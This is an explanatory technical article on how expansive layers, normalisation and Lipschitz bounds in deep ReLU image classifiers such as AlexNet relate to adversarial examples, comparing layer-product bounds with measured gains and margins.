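# How expansive layers in deep ReLU networks amplify small input changes, and what this has to do with adversarial examples

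## How a layer magnifies a small change in its input

A neural network that classifies images is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values as a list of numbers, each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list holds one score per class. The network picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Researchers found such inputs for deep image classifiers more than a decade ago. The change is often too small to see on a screen, but it alters the scores enough to put a different class first. One possible explanation is that a layer can produce a larger change in its output than it received in its input, and stacking such layers multiplies the effect.

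A few terms make this precise. A perturbation is a small change added to an input, and its size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gain of a layer, or of a whole network, is the size of the change that comes out divided by the size of the change that went in. A layer is expansive if its gain exceeds one for at least one perturbation, and contractive if its gain never exceeds one. (Mathematicians are often stricter: Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, reserve "contraction" for a bound strictly below one.)

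### Inside one layer

A layer in a deep ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix W of learned weights and adds a list of constants. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks also normalise the signal before or after the ReLU, dividing it by a factor r to restore its usual scale.

The added constants cancel when one output is subtracted from another, so only W affects the distance between outputs. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by its own factor. These factors are its singular values, the largest of which is σ₁. If a perturbation has components c₁, c₂ and so on along those input directions, the squared length of the output change is σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …. This is at most σ₁² times the squared length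 of the perturbation, so the matrix enlarges distances by at most a factor of σ₁, its spectral norm. It reaches that limit when the perturbation points along the direction stretched by σ₁.

The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. Two positive numbers keep their difference, two negative numbers both become zero, and a positive and a negative number move closer together because the negative one becomes zero. *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) gives a short proof of the general inequality |max(x, a) − max(y, a)| ≤ |x − y|, of which the ReLU is the case a = 0. In a network made only of matrices and ReLUs, any growth in the distance between inputs therefore comes from the matrices.

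Normalisation can also amplify small changes. Dividing two signals by the same r divides their difference by r too, which multiplies the gain by 1/r, so an r of 0.01 raises it a hundredfold. Batch normalisation, the usual method in image networks, does this after training by dividing each signal by a stored estimate of that signal's standard deviation. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) calculates its largest gain as the largest ratio of learned scale to standard deviation among the layer's signals. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, leaving the learned scale aside, the slope is large only where the variance is small. The signals that vary least over the training data are therefore amplified most. This amplification is not simple to remove, because networks whose batch normalisation had a largest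 gain of one tended to diverge or fail to train, as *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports. That paper uses a learned cap on the gain instead.

Some normalisation steps recompute r from each input, and the 1/r rule then needs a correction. Root-mean-square normalisation, for example, divides a signal by its own root-mean-square size. *Transforming Rank* (2026) splits the Jacobian of this step, the matrix that describes how outputs respond to very small changes around one input, into a rescaling by 1/r and a projection that removes the signal's own direction. That direction drops out because making the whole signal one per cent longer changes nothing after the division. A small change at right angles to the signal is still multiplied by 1/r, which is about 0.28 for the signal (3, 4) and about 28 for (0.03, 0.04). Unlike a fixed factor, a recomputed one also counteracts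 earlier stretching, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) observes, because a step that enlarges the signal makes the next division stronger by the same proportion.

### Expansive does not mean wide

Some papers use "expansive" and "contractive" to describe a layer's width. In *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors*, Cocola (2022) calls a layer expansive when it has more outputs than inputs and contractive when it has fewer. A layer that is expansive in this sense need not amplify its input. In random networks with weights scaled as Cocola assumes, each ReLU removes roughly half of the signal's squared length, so the output of a d-layer network is shorter than its input by a factor of about 2^(d/2). Ten layers shrink a signal about 32-fold, even if each layer is wider than the one before it.

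Width instead affects whether a layer loses information. Puthawala, Kothari and Lassas (2020), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, proved that a ReLU layer must be at least twice as wide as its input to give different inputs different outputs, and that twice the width can be enough. For example, a layer that turns each number x into the pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) doubles the width and loses no information, but it never moves two inputs farther apart. A layer that multiplies a single input by three to give a single output is expansive in the sense used here, although it adds no width.

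### Three layers by hand

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its matrix, diag(3, 0.5), multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0.5, and a normalisation step then divides both by 0.5. As long as all the numbers are positive, the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The layer's gain is 3/0.5 = 6 for a change in the first number and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for a change in the second.

Three of these layers in a row turn the input (1, 1) into (6, 1), then (36, 1), then (216, 1). They turn (1.01, 1) into (218.16, 1), so a change of 0.01 in the first number grows to 2.16, a gain of 216. The same change to the second number would stay at 0.01.

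Suppose each layer also swaps its two outputs. The swap doesn't change any lengths, so each layer still has gains of 6 and 1. But a change that the first layer multiplies by 6 now enters the second layer in the position with gain 1, and the third layer multiplies it by 6 again. The largest gain of the stack is therefore 36, although the product of the layers' largest gains is still 216.

### Typical gain, worst-case gain and the layer-product bound

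The example already contains three different numbers, and much confusion about amplification comes from mixing them up.

Typical gain is the growth of a perturbation in a random direction. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that for small random noise with independent entries, the cross terms average out, so the mean squared output change is the noise variance times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same identity with random entries of plus or minus one. Noise on n inputs has a mean squared length of n times its variance, so the typical gain is the square root of (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/n.

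The worst-case gain is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a perturbation. Around a given input, it equals the largest singular value of the Jacobian, and the perturbation that achieves it lies along the corresponding right singular vector, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) explains. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest gain between any two inputs. If this constant is at most one, the network is called 1-Lipschitz and never increases the distance between two inputs.

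The layer-product bound multiplies the largest gains of the separate layers. It can be far higher than the network's actual largest gain but never lower, because the gain across two successive layers is the product of their gains, and neither can exceed its own maximum.

| Three-layer stack | Typical gain | Largest gain | Layer-product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, 2 inputs | 153 | 216 | 216 |
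| Axes swapped, 2 inputs | 26 | 36 | 216 |
| Aligned, plus 9,998 more inputs with gain 1 | 2.4 | 216 | 216 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to images, which have thousands of inputs. Random noise there grows by a factor of 2.4, so testing the network with noise would not reveal that a change in one direction grows by a factor of 216. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes real adversarial perturbations as taking fairly little computation to find but rarely occurring by chance unless they are large.

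How much the layer-product bound overestimates a network's maximum amplification depends on how the layers line up. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that the bound is exact only if each matrix, followed by the ReLU, maps the direction it stretches most to the direction the next matrix stretches most. For wide layers with randomly oriented top directions and all other singular values negligible, they calculated that each ReLU step between two matrices multiplies the overestimate by about π. With five matrices, the bound would be about a hundred times too high. They call this an ideal case because the layers of a trained network are not oriented independently.

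Scaman and Virmaux trained small ReLU networks, with 20 neurons per layer, on data with only two inputs, so that a grid search could come close to the true Lipschitz constant. With four layers, the upper bound was 33 and the search found 6.6. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the search found 17.1. The extra depth multiplied the bound by nearly 600 and the search result by less than three. A grid search is impossible for a real image network, and they also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

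Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore estimated the constant from below using the largest gain around any sampled data point, and from above using the layer-product bound. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. To test which was closer to the true value, they blended together the 1,000 images with the highest gain for ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family. The gains rose by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two inputs, which they could check directly, the largest gain was 136 at the training points and 144 over a million points covering the whole input region, while the bound was 389. Sampling can miss steeper spots, but the bound for a deep, ordinarily trained network seems to have almost nothing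 to do with how that network behaves near real images. It remains popular because it is easy to compute. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the bound is loose partly because it holds for any activation function that never enlarges a distance, and so does not use the fact that the ReLU's slope always lies between zero and one.

### Gain counts only against the margin

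To change the predicted class, a perturbation must overcome the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Even the right gain is therefore not enough to determine whether a network has adversarial examples.

The two outputs of the aligned stack can be read as scores for two classes. At the input (1, 1), the scores are 216 and 1, and reversing their order would require cutting the first coordinate of the input from 1 to below 1/216, a change almost as large as the coordinate itself. At (0.01, 1), the scores are 2.16 and 1, and a change of 0.0054 is enough. The network and its gain are the same in both cases, so the gain alone does not determine whether a small change can reverse the order of the scores.

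Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the gain from 216 to 21,600, but it also raises every margin a hundredfold, so every decision and the distance to the nearest input with a different answer stay the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use the reverse argument in *Pay attention to your loss*. Any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, and dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and the same weakness to attack. A network with a low gain can also draw complicated boundaries between classes. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, which the network could fit only by memorizing individual pictures.

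Khromov and Singh found that training raised the measured gain of one small network 63-fold. Training also widens the margin between the scores of different classes, so a higher gain does not by itself mean that the network is easier to fool. The ratio of margin to gain accounts for both changes. When the gain is the network's Lipschitz constant, dividing this ratio by √2 gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

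Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34 at the same image, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24.

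## AlexNet: what multiplying the layers' singular values shows

AlexNet, an early success of deep learning in computer vision, sorts photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes. It has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, followed by three fully connected layers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples, found them for AlexNet and several other networks, and calculated how much each of AlexNet's layers could enlarge a change in its input. Scaman and Virmaux trace the layer-product bound for neural networks to that calculation.

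Earlier in 2013, Biggio and colleagues had already used gradients to construct inputs that evade simpler classifiers, such as detectors of malicious PDF files. The surprise was that changes too small to see could cause errors in deep networks that otherwise recognised images well.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues took an image and a wrong label, and looked for the shortest perturbation that would make the network give the image that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised the size of the perturbation times a weight c, plus the network's loss for the wrong label, which is low when the network favours that label. They used a standard gradient-based optimiser for each c, and adjusted c until the network gave the image the wrong label. For a deep network this gives only an approximate answer,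 so a shorter perturbation may exist.

The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that the network classified them as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. If the AlexNet figure follows the same definition, a typical pixel changed by less than two steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Over AlexNet's roughly 150,000 colour values, the change would have a Euclidean length of about 2.5, compared with about 194 for a uniformly mid-grey picture.

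"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured the adversarial distortion that reduced a model's accuracy on its MNIST training images to zero. This distortion was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4 to 5% of images. Even noise of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%. The networks therefore failed on changes in chosen directions that were much smaller than the random changes they tolerated.

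Three of the six MNIST models had no hidden layers. Each multiplied the pixels by one matrix and picked the highest score, so amplification could not build up from layer to layer. Yet an average distortion of 0.062 was enough to make the least regularised of them misclassify images, about the same as for the deeper networks. At least on MNIST, then, adversarial examples do not require a stack of expansive layers, which fits the linear explanation researchers later proposed. A heavy penalty on large weights raised the distortion needed to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

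Amplification also does not explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Perturbations computed for one network caused the other to misclassify 5.9% of images, and 43% when enlarged to a distortion of 0.1. Noise of that size caused errors on 2.7%. The singular values of one network show how far it can stretch a change, but not why a network trained on different images is sensitive to changes in similar directions. Szegedy and colleagues note that their analysis of the layers does not attempt to explain this similarity.

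### A bound for every layer

The gain of a ReLU layer is at most the spectral norm of its matrix. A fully connected layer's matrix is available directly, but a convolutional layer's matrix is enormous. Written out in full, the matrix of AlexNet's first layer would have more than 40 billion entries, most of them zero.

Szegedy and colleagues used the Fourier transform to find a convolutional layer's spectral norm without writing out the layer's full matrix. The transform splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies and preserves lengths, apart from a fixed scale factor. If we ignore the edges of the image, a convolution that moves one pixel at a time acts on each frequency separately, so each frequency has its own small matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The largest spectral norm among these small matrices is the spectral norm of the whole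 layer.

For example, a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour turns a uniform row of pixels into zeros, so its gain at the lowest frequency is zero. It doubles every value in the alternating row +1, −1, +1, −1, so its gain at the highest frequency is two. This is the largest gain at any frequency, so the filter's spectral norm is two.

AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, which makes some frequencies indistinguishable in the output. The calculation has to treat these frequencies in groups of 16, so each small matrix has 96 rows, one per filter, and 48 columns, one for each combination of three colours and 16 frequencies.

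The original AlexNet also contains contrast normalisation, which Szegedy and colleagues model as dividing a signal x by (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1. They bound its gain by ε^(−γ). The gain is closest to this limit when the signal is near zero, where the divisor is smallest. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the step could enlarge a change up to tenfold, but if ε is at least 1, it could not enlarge a change. Their list of layer bounds does not include this step.

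The table shows their eight bounds beside a later set for a separately trained AlexNet, from *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018).

| Layer | Bound, 2013 | Bound, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 6.78 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 6.54 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 13.39 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 16.09 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | not included |
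| Fully connected 2 | 4 | not included |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | not included |
| Product | about 790,000 | about 2,510 |

Multiplying the layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues list gives about 790,000, although no single bound is above 11. They don't calculate this product themselves. Eight layers that each enlarged a change by a factor of about 5.5 would give the same total.

Strictly, 790,000 is not an upper bound for AlexNet, even without the contrast normalisation. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, never enlarges a change. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) showed that it can when the windows overlap. AlexNet's windows are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so a single pixel can be the largest value in four windows. A change to that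 pixel then appears four times in the output, so the output change is √4 = 2 times as long as the input change. AlexNet's three such pooling layers together raise the bound eightfold, to about 6.3 million.

### Figures that count different things

Scaman and Virmaux calculated a layer-product bound of 36.2 million for AlexNet, 46 times the product from 2013. They attribute the difference to the two networks having different trained weights. Each training run of the AlexNet architecture produces different singular values.

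They also tried to tighten the bound by accounting for how neighbouring layers line up. Their method, SeqLip, looks at each pair of successive matrices and finds the setting of the ReLUs between them that lets the most change through. This gave 5.45 million, six to seven times lower. For layers as large as AlexNet's, they kept only the 200 largest singular values and searched for the ReLU settings step by step, so the result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. Avant and Morgansen got 174 million when they ran SeqLip on another trained copy of AlexNet.

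Zou and colleagues' product for the same network, 2,510, is far lower than the 2013 product, mostly because they left out the three fully connected layers, which contribute a factor of 50 to the 2013 product. Another factor of ten comes from the first convolutional layer, where their bound is 0.26 instead of 2.75. For the other four convolutional layers, their product is about two thirds higher than the one from 2013. Their copy of AlexNet also has no contrast normalisation, and like Scaman and Virmaux they include no factor for overlapping pooling.

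The scale of the pixel values may explain the difference in the first layer's gain. Zou and colleagues used values from 0 to 255. A network that receives larger numbers can produce the same signals with smaller weights, so its gain is lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, their product of 2,510 would be 255 times larger, or about 640,000. Szegedy and colleagues ran their search on the scale from 0 to 1 but do not say which scale they used for their first-layer bound, so the two products cannot be compared exactly.

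### From 2,510 to 0.0073

Zou and colleagues also ran AlexNet on a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs. For each pair, they divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio was 0.0073, about 1/340,000 of their bound. That ratio would be 1.9 if pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so the low figure does not mean that AlexNet suppresses all changes. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network that merges the outputs of parallel filters, the bound was 9.67 trillion and the largest ratio was 0.048.

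A third measurement shows where the gap arises. For a given image, Zou and colleagues recorded which ReLUs were active and which values survived the pooling. They deleted everything else from the layers' matrices and multiplied the matrices together. The largest singular value of the result is the worst-case gain for very small changes around that image. Over 500 images it ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6, though the reported maximum is 1.44. The layer-product bound is about 1,700 times higher than that maximum, and the largest ratio between pairs of photographs is about 200 times lower.

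The factor of 1,700 comes from how the layers combine. As in the three-layer stack with swapped outputs, the layers' most-stretched directions usually do not line up, and a layer's most-stretched direction may even be one that the earlier layers cannot produce. ReLUs and pooling also discard part of any change. When Zou and colleagues removed the ReLUs from the trained networks and measured the image pairs again, the largest ratio rose about 12-fold for AlexNet and about 23,000-fold, to 1,100, for GoogLeNet. These increases are only a rough guide to the ReLUs' effect, because the networks were not trained to work without them. Some of the 1,700 may also be real gain at images outside the sample of 500.

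The remaining factor of 200 comes from comparing whole photographs. The difference between two random photographs is a long vector, and there is no reason to expect it to point in the direction the network stretches most. That direction also varies from image to image, and the gain is high only close to each image. When Zou and colleagues moved away from an image along its most-stretched direction, the gain fell steadily as the step grew. Sampling even many pairs of photographs therefore reveals little about the worst case.

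They then used the most-stretched direction as an attack. For each of 50 images, they moved along it until AlexNet changed its answer, in one case from king snake to loggerhead turtle. This took steps with lengths on the order of 1,000, measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Per pixel, that is a distortion of about 0.01 on the scale Szegedy and colleagues used, somewhat more than their 0.0065. Moving equally far in 1,000 random directions changed the answer much less reliably. The direction of greatest local gain was therefore a good one for an attack, which supports the amplification account. But the gain along that direction had fallen far below its value at the original image by the time the answer changed, so the local gain does not predict how large a step the attack needs.

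Scaman and Virmaux found a similar gap in a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. The layer-product bound was 4.5 million, SeqLip gave 820,000, and a search for the steepest point found a gain of 108. They suspect that the search missed steeper points, as the same kind of search had done in their small two-input networks.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same ReLUs stay active. The largest gain in any one region is easy to calculate, but the Lipschitz constant is the highest of these gains over all regions, which is hard to find because there are so many of them.

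*Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which finding the Lipschitz constant reduces to choosing among a set of vectors. The network has one hidden layer and adds up its ReLUs to produce a single output. Each ReLU has a weight vector, and in any region the network's slope is the sum of the vectors whose ReLUs are active. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any selection of these vectors can give. With the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, 2), the best selection leaves out the second and gives (4, 2), with a length of about 4.5. Three vectors allow only eight selections, but fifty allow more than a quadrillion, and adding another vector can change which of the others belong in the best selection.

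Scaman and Virmaux's proof that the problem is NP-hard uses the same structure. They show that a fast method for two-layer networks would also solve a maximisation problem over on-off choices that is known to be NP-hard.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved a related result in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* for two other measures of length, the sum of absolute changes and the largest single change. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor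 that grows almost as fast as the size of the network's description.

Having few inputs would help, because fewer combinations of active ReLUs could occur. But the number of regions still grows as a power of the network's width, with an exponent that rises with the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues proved, again under the exponential time hypothesis, that no exact method can do essentially better than checking the regions one by one. Das and colleagues extended this to the Euclidean constant of the simple networks in the puzzle above, and an AI pipeline and two other research groups independently proved similar results. AlexNet has about 150,000 inputs, which makes checking every region infeasible. However, these theorems concern worst-case weights and do not rule out a faster method for a particular trained network.

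### Bounds around one image

A bound on the gain near one image is easier to tighten than a bound for all inputs, because many ReLUs that are off at the image cannot switch on within a short distance of it. Suppose a ReLU receives −5 at the image and its weight vector has length 2. A change of length 1 in the layer's input can raise the value the ReLU receives by at most 2, to −3, so the ReLU stays off and its row of the matrix can be left out of the bound. A change of length 3 could raise that value by 6, to 1. The ReLU's output would then rise by only 1, so the row can be scaled by one sixth.

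*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020) developed this idea for single layers and showed how to chain them together. The bound for one layer limits how large a change can reach the next, and the size of that change determines which ReLUs can switch on there. The bound for the chained layers is far below the layer-product bound for small input changes and approaches it as the permitted change grows. Avant and Morgansen's improved 2021 version took 16 seconds for AlexNet on a desktop computer and 52 minutes for VGG-16, a deeper ImageNet classifier.

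The local bound increases the certified radius, but the gain is limited. For one image and a small MNIST network, it raised the radius from 0.0005 to 0.05. For one image and a CIFAR-10 network, it raised the radius from 0.0004 to 0.004, while the smallest adversarial change that attacks found had length 2.6. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example could therefore be anywhere between 0.004 and 2.6, a range spanning a factor of about 600. Avant and Morgansen expected the bound to be loose for deep networks because combining the layers' bounds still assumes that the worst case in one layer feeds the worst case in the next.

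### What a large bound proves

Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", although small bounds guarantee that there are none. They therefore suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

Even the guarantee has to be judged relative to the margin, since rescaling the scores changes both. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found that the margin also matters for how well a network classifies new images. As they trained a network much like AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin fell.

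A rough calculation suggests that an attack on AlexNet needs far less amplification than the bound allows. Suppose that an image has a margin of 10 and that pixel values range from 0 to 1. A bound of 790,000 would then certify a radius of about 0.000009. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found had a length of about 2.5 and would need an overall gain of only about 3 to overcome that margin. AlexNet could be just as easy to fool even if its true Lipschitz constant were thousands of times smaller than its layer-product bound.

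## A ten-layer digit classifier: small normalisation factors after ReLU

Szegedy and colleagues left AlexNet's normalisation step out of their list of layer bounds. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2017) found in *On the Importance of Consistency in Training Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of step could be a main source of amplification in a much smaller network. They trained fully connected networks on the MNIST digits and rescaled the signal before each hidden layer. With ReLUs, the deeper layers often divided the signal by small numbers, which enlarged any perturbation it carried. They then replaced the ReLU with the absolute value and penalised large weights. They calculated that the resulting ten-layer network had a gain of at most 0.27, and concluded that a network can be "simultaneously deep and stable".

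### Why the network needed rescaling

Ye and colleagues mainly wanted to train deep networks with a second-order method, which uses the correlations among a layer's inputs to correct each weight update, and adversarial examples were a side issue. The method worked for a network with two hidden layers of 128 units each, but when they extended the network to ten layers, no training method made any progress. They had noticed that signals could shrink with depth. For example, the first layer's inputs might lie between −1 and 1, and a deeper layer's between −0.001 and 0.001.

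They therefore divided the inputs to each hidden layer by their root mean square, which they estimated from small batches of training images and smoothed across batches. Unlike batch normalisation, their method does not subtract the mean or multiply by a learned scale. They considered the learned scale redundant for a second-order method, and had seen signs that a scale above one could make a network unstable. With the rescaling, the ten-layer ReLU network reached a test error of 1.9% after 20 passes through the training data. The best first-order method they tried reached 4.13%.

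The absolute value activation, called ModU, was introduced to help with training. A ReLU blocks the training signal at every unit whose input is negative, whereas the absolute value only reverses the signal's sign. Networks 50 layers deep and 20 units wide trained successfully with absolute values, but their loss exploded with ReLUs.

In shallower networks, the absolute value made accuracy slightly worse, and Ye and colleagues suspect this is why few people use it. This effect may depend on the network. *Improving Classification Neural Networks by using Absolute activation function (MNIST/LeNET-5 example)* (2023) reports better accuracy with absolute values than with ReLUs in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. According to *A Lightweight and Gradient-Stable Neural Layer* (2021), early research on piecewise linear networks had already used the function, but it never became popular. Some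 later 1-Lipschitz networks use it because it preserves the length of a signal.

### How the ReLU lowers the factor

Suppose a signal with a root mean square of 1 enters a hidden layer whose matrix preserves lengths, and the resulting values are spread symmetrically around zero. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which halves the mean square. The next normalisation factor is therefore √0.5, or about 0.71, and dividing by it multiplies a change in an active unit by 1.41. Taking the absolute value instead leaves every square unchanged, so the factor stays at 1 and a small change keeps its size. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' observation that, with absolute values and little or no penalty on the weights, the factors were "mostly around 1.0".

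A typical perturbation does not grow in the ReLU network, despite the smaller normalisation factor. The ReLU removes about half of its squared length, the part on inactive units, and dividing by the normalisation factor doubles the squared length of the rest. But the ReLU removes nothing from a perturbation that falls entirely on active units, so the division makes it 1.41 times longer.

In a network with ten hidden layers, nine square matrices connect one hidden layer to the next. Each forms a block with a ReLU and a division, and the layer-product bound for all nine blocks is 1.41⁹, or about 22.6. The actual worst case is lower, because a change that falls only on active units in one layer usually spreads over both active and inactive units in the next. For very wide layers with random length-preserving matrices and a random half of the units active, random-matrix theory gives a largest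 gain of √(nⁿ/(n−1)ⁿ⁻¹) after n blocks (n ≥ 2). After nine blocks, the largest gain is about 4.8, while the typical gain is still 1.

The absolute value preserves the length of small changes, but it moves unrelated signals closer together because it maps a number and its negative to the same value. Its factor does not reflect this drawback. The last row of the table shows the effect for two independent signals with normally distributed values.

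| One block with a length-preserving matrix | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation factor | 0.71 | 1 |
| Largest gain for a small change | 1.41 | 1 |
| Typical gain for a small change | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between unrelated signals, after ÷ before | 0.83 | 0.60 |

A classifier has to keep images of different digits apart. If a block shrinks the distance between them to 60% but leaves a perturbation's length unchanged, the perturbation grows relative to the difference it must overcome. Training can produce weights that avoid much of this shrinkage, but a factor of 1 does not show that it has.

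The halving also can't explain factors far below 0.71, because each normalisation restores the signal's scale before the next matrix, so the effect doesn't build up across layers. Much smaller factors could arise if most values entering the ReLU were negative. For example, if these values are normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation below zero, only 16% of the units are active, and they carry less than 4% of the mean square. The factor is then about 0.19 times the root mean square before the ReLU, and a change confined to the active units grows about fivefold. Even a typical change roughly doubles, because the ReLU removes 84% of its squared length but 96% of the signal's.

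Small weights can also make the factors small, without amplifying changes relative to the signal. At the start of training, Ye and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. A layer with 128 inputs then produces values with a root mean square of about 0.11, which a ReLU lowers to 0.08. Dividing by 0.08 enlarges a change more than twelvefold, but the matrix has already shrunk that change along with the signal. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that multiplying a signal by any positive number makes no difference after normalisation. A small factor therefore indicates amplification only if it is small compared with the matrix's largest singular value. Ye and colleagues give no values for their ReLU factors, so we don't know how much amplification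 these caused.

### From 1230.6 to 0.27

For the network with absolute values, Ye and colleagues did compare the two quantities. They multiplied the largest singular values of all the matrices and divided the product by the smallest normalisation factor of each normalisation step. The absolute value contributes a factor of 1.

Direct training on MNIST gave a bound of 1230.6, an average factor of about two per layer (2^10 = 1,024). Untrained random weights would give a similar bound. The largest singular value of a large square matrix of independent, normally distributed weights is about twice the factor by which the matrix stretches a typical signal, so with absolute values, each hidden block would contribute a factor of about two.

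Like any layer-product bound, 1230.6 may be far above the actual Lipschitz constant. Tighter methods exist for networks of about this size. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used convex optimisation to calculate bounds that almost matched the true constant for networks trained on MNIST.

Ye and colleagues then trained the network with a weight decay of 0.001, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, and the bound fell to 0.27. If the calculation is right, no perturbation can change the scores by more than 0.27 times its own length.

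### The missing margin

Such a small change in the scores could alter the answer only if the margin is small enough. Ye and colleagues reported no margins and ran no attack on either network. They plotted test errors for several strengths of weight decay, but these only measure how often the network misclassifies unaltered images.

In MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough to fool one network. Over 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, that is a change of length about 1.6. On the same scale, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.27 is safe from all changes of that length if its margin is above about 0.62. With a bound of 1230.6, the margin would have to exceed 2,800. The regularised network might well meet its much lower requirement, which would give it a useful guarantee, but weight decay can shrink the margins as well as the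 gain.

The bound alone doesn't show how easy a network is to fool, because rescaling the scores changes the gain and the margins by the same factor. Dividing the directly trained network's last-layer weights and constants by about 4,560 would also lower its bound to 0.27, but the network would be just as easy to fool.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives a guarantee for networks made of contractive blocks. It holds only if the margin is larger than the product of the perturbation's largest change to any input value, the gain of the blocks and the sum of the absolute weights in the last layer. Adding contractive blocks lowers this product, but this helps only if the margin falls more slowly.

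### Why the hidden blocks cannot supply the reduction

A short argument narrows down where the 0.27 can come from. In a hidden block with as many outputs as inputs and no biases, the input has a root mean square of 1, and the division at the end returns the output to that scale. The matrix can multiply the root mean square by at most its largest singular value σ₁, and neither the ReLU nor the absolute value can increase it. The normalisation factor r is the root mean square before this division, so r is at most σ₁, and σ₁/r is at least 1.

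Ye and colleagues do not state whether the network stores a separate factor for each unit, but the same holds if it does. The mean of the squared factors is then at most σ₁², so the smallest factor cannot be larger than σ₁.

The limit applies to the block's actual gain as well as to the bound. With fixed factors and no biases, lengthening the input by one per cent lengthens the output by one per cent. Because the block restores the signal's scale, at least some signals come out no shorter than they went in, so small changes along those signals don't shrink either. The block therefore can't shrink every distance, though it need not enlarge any.

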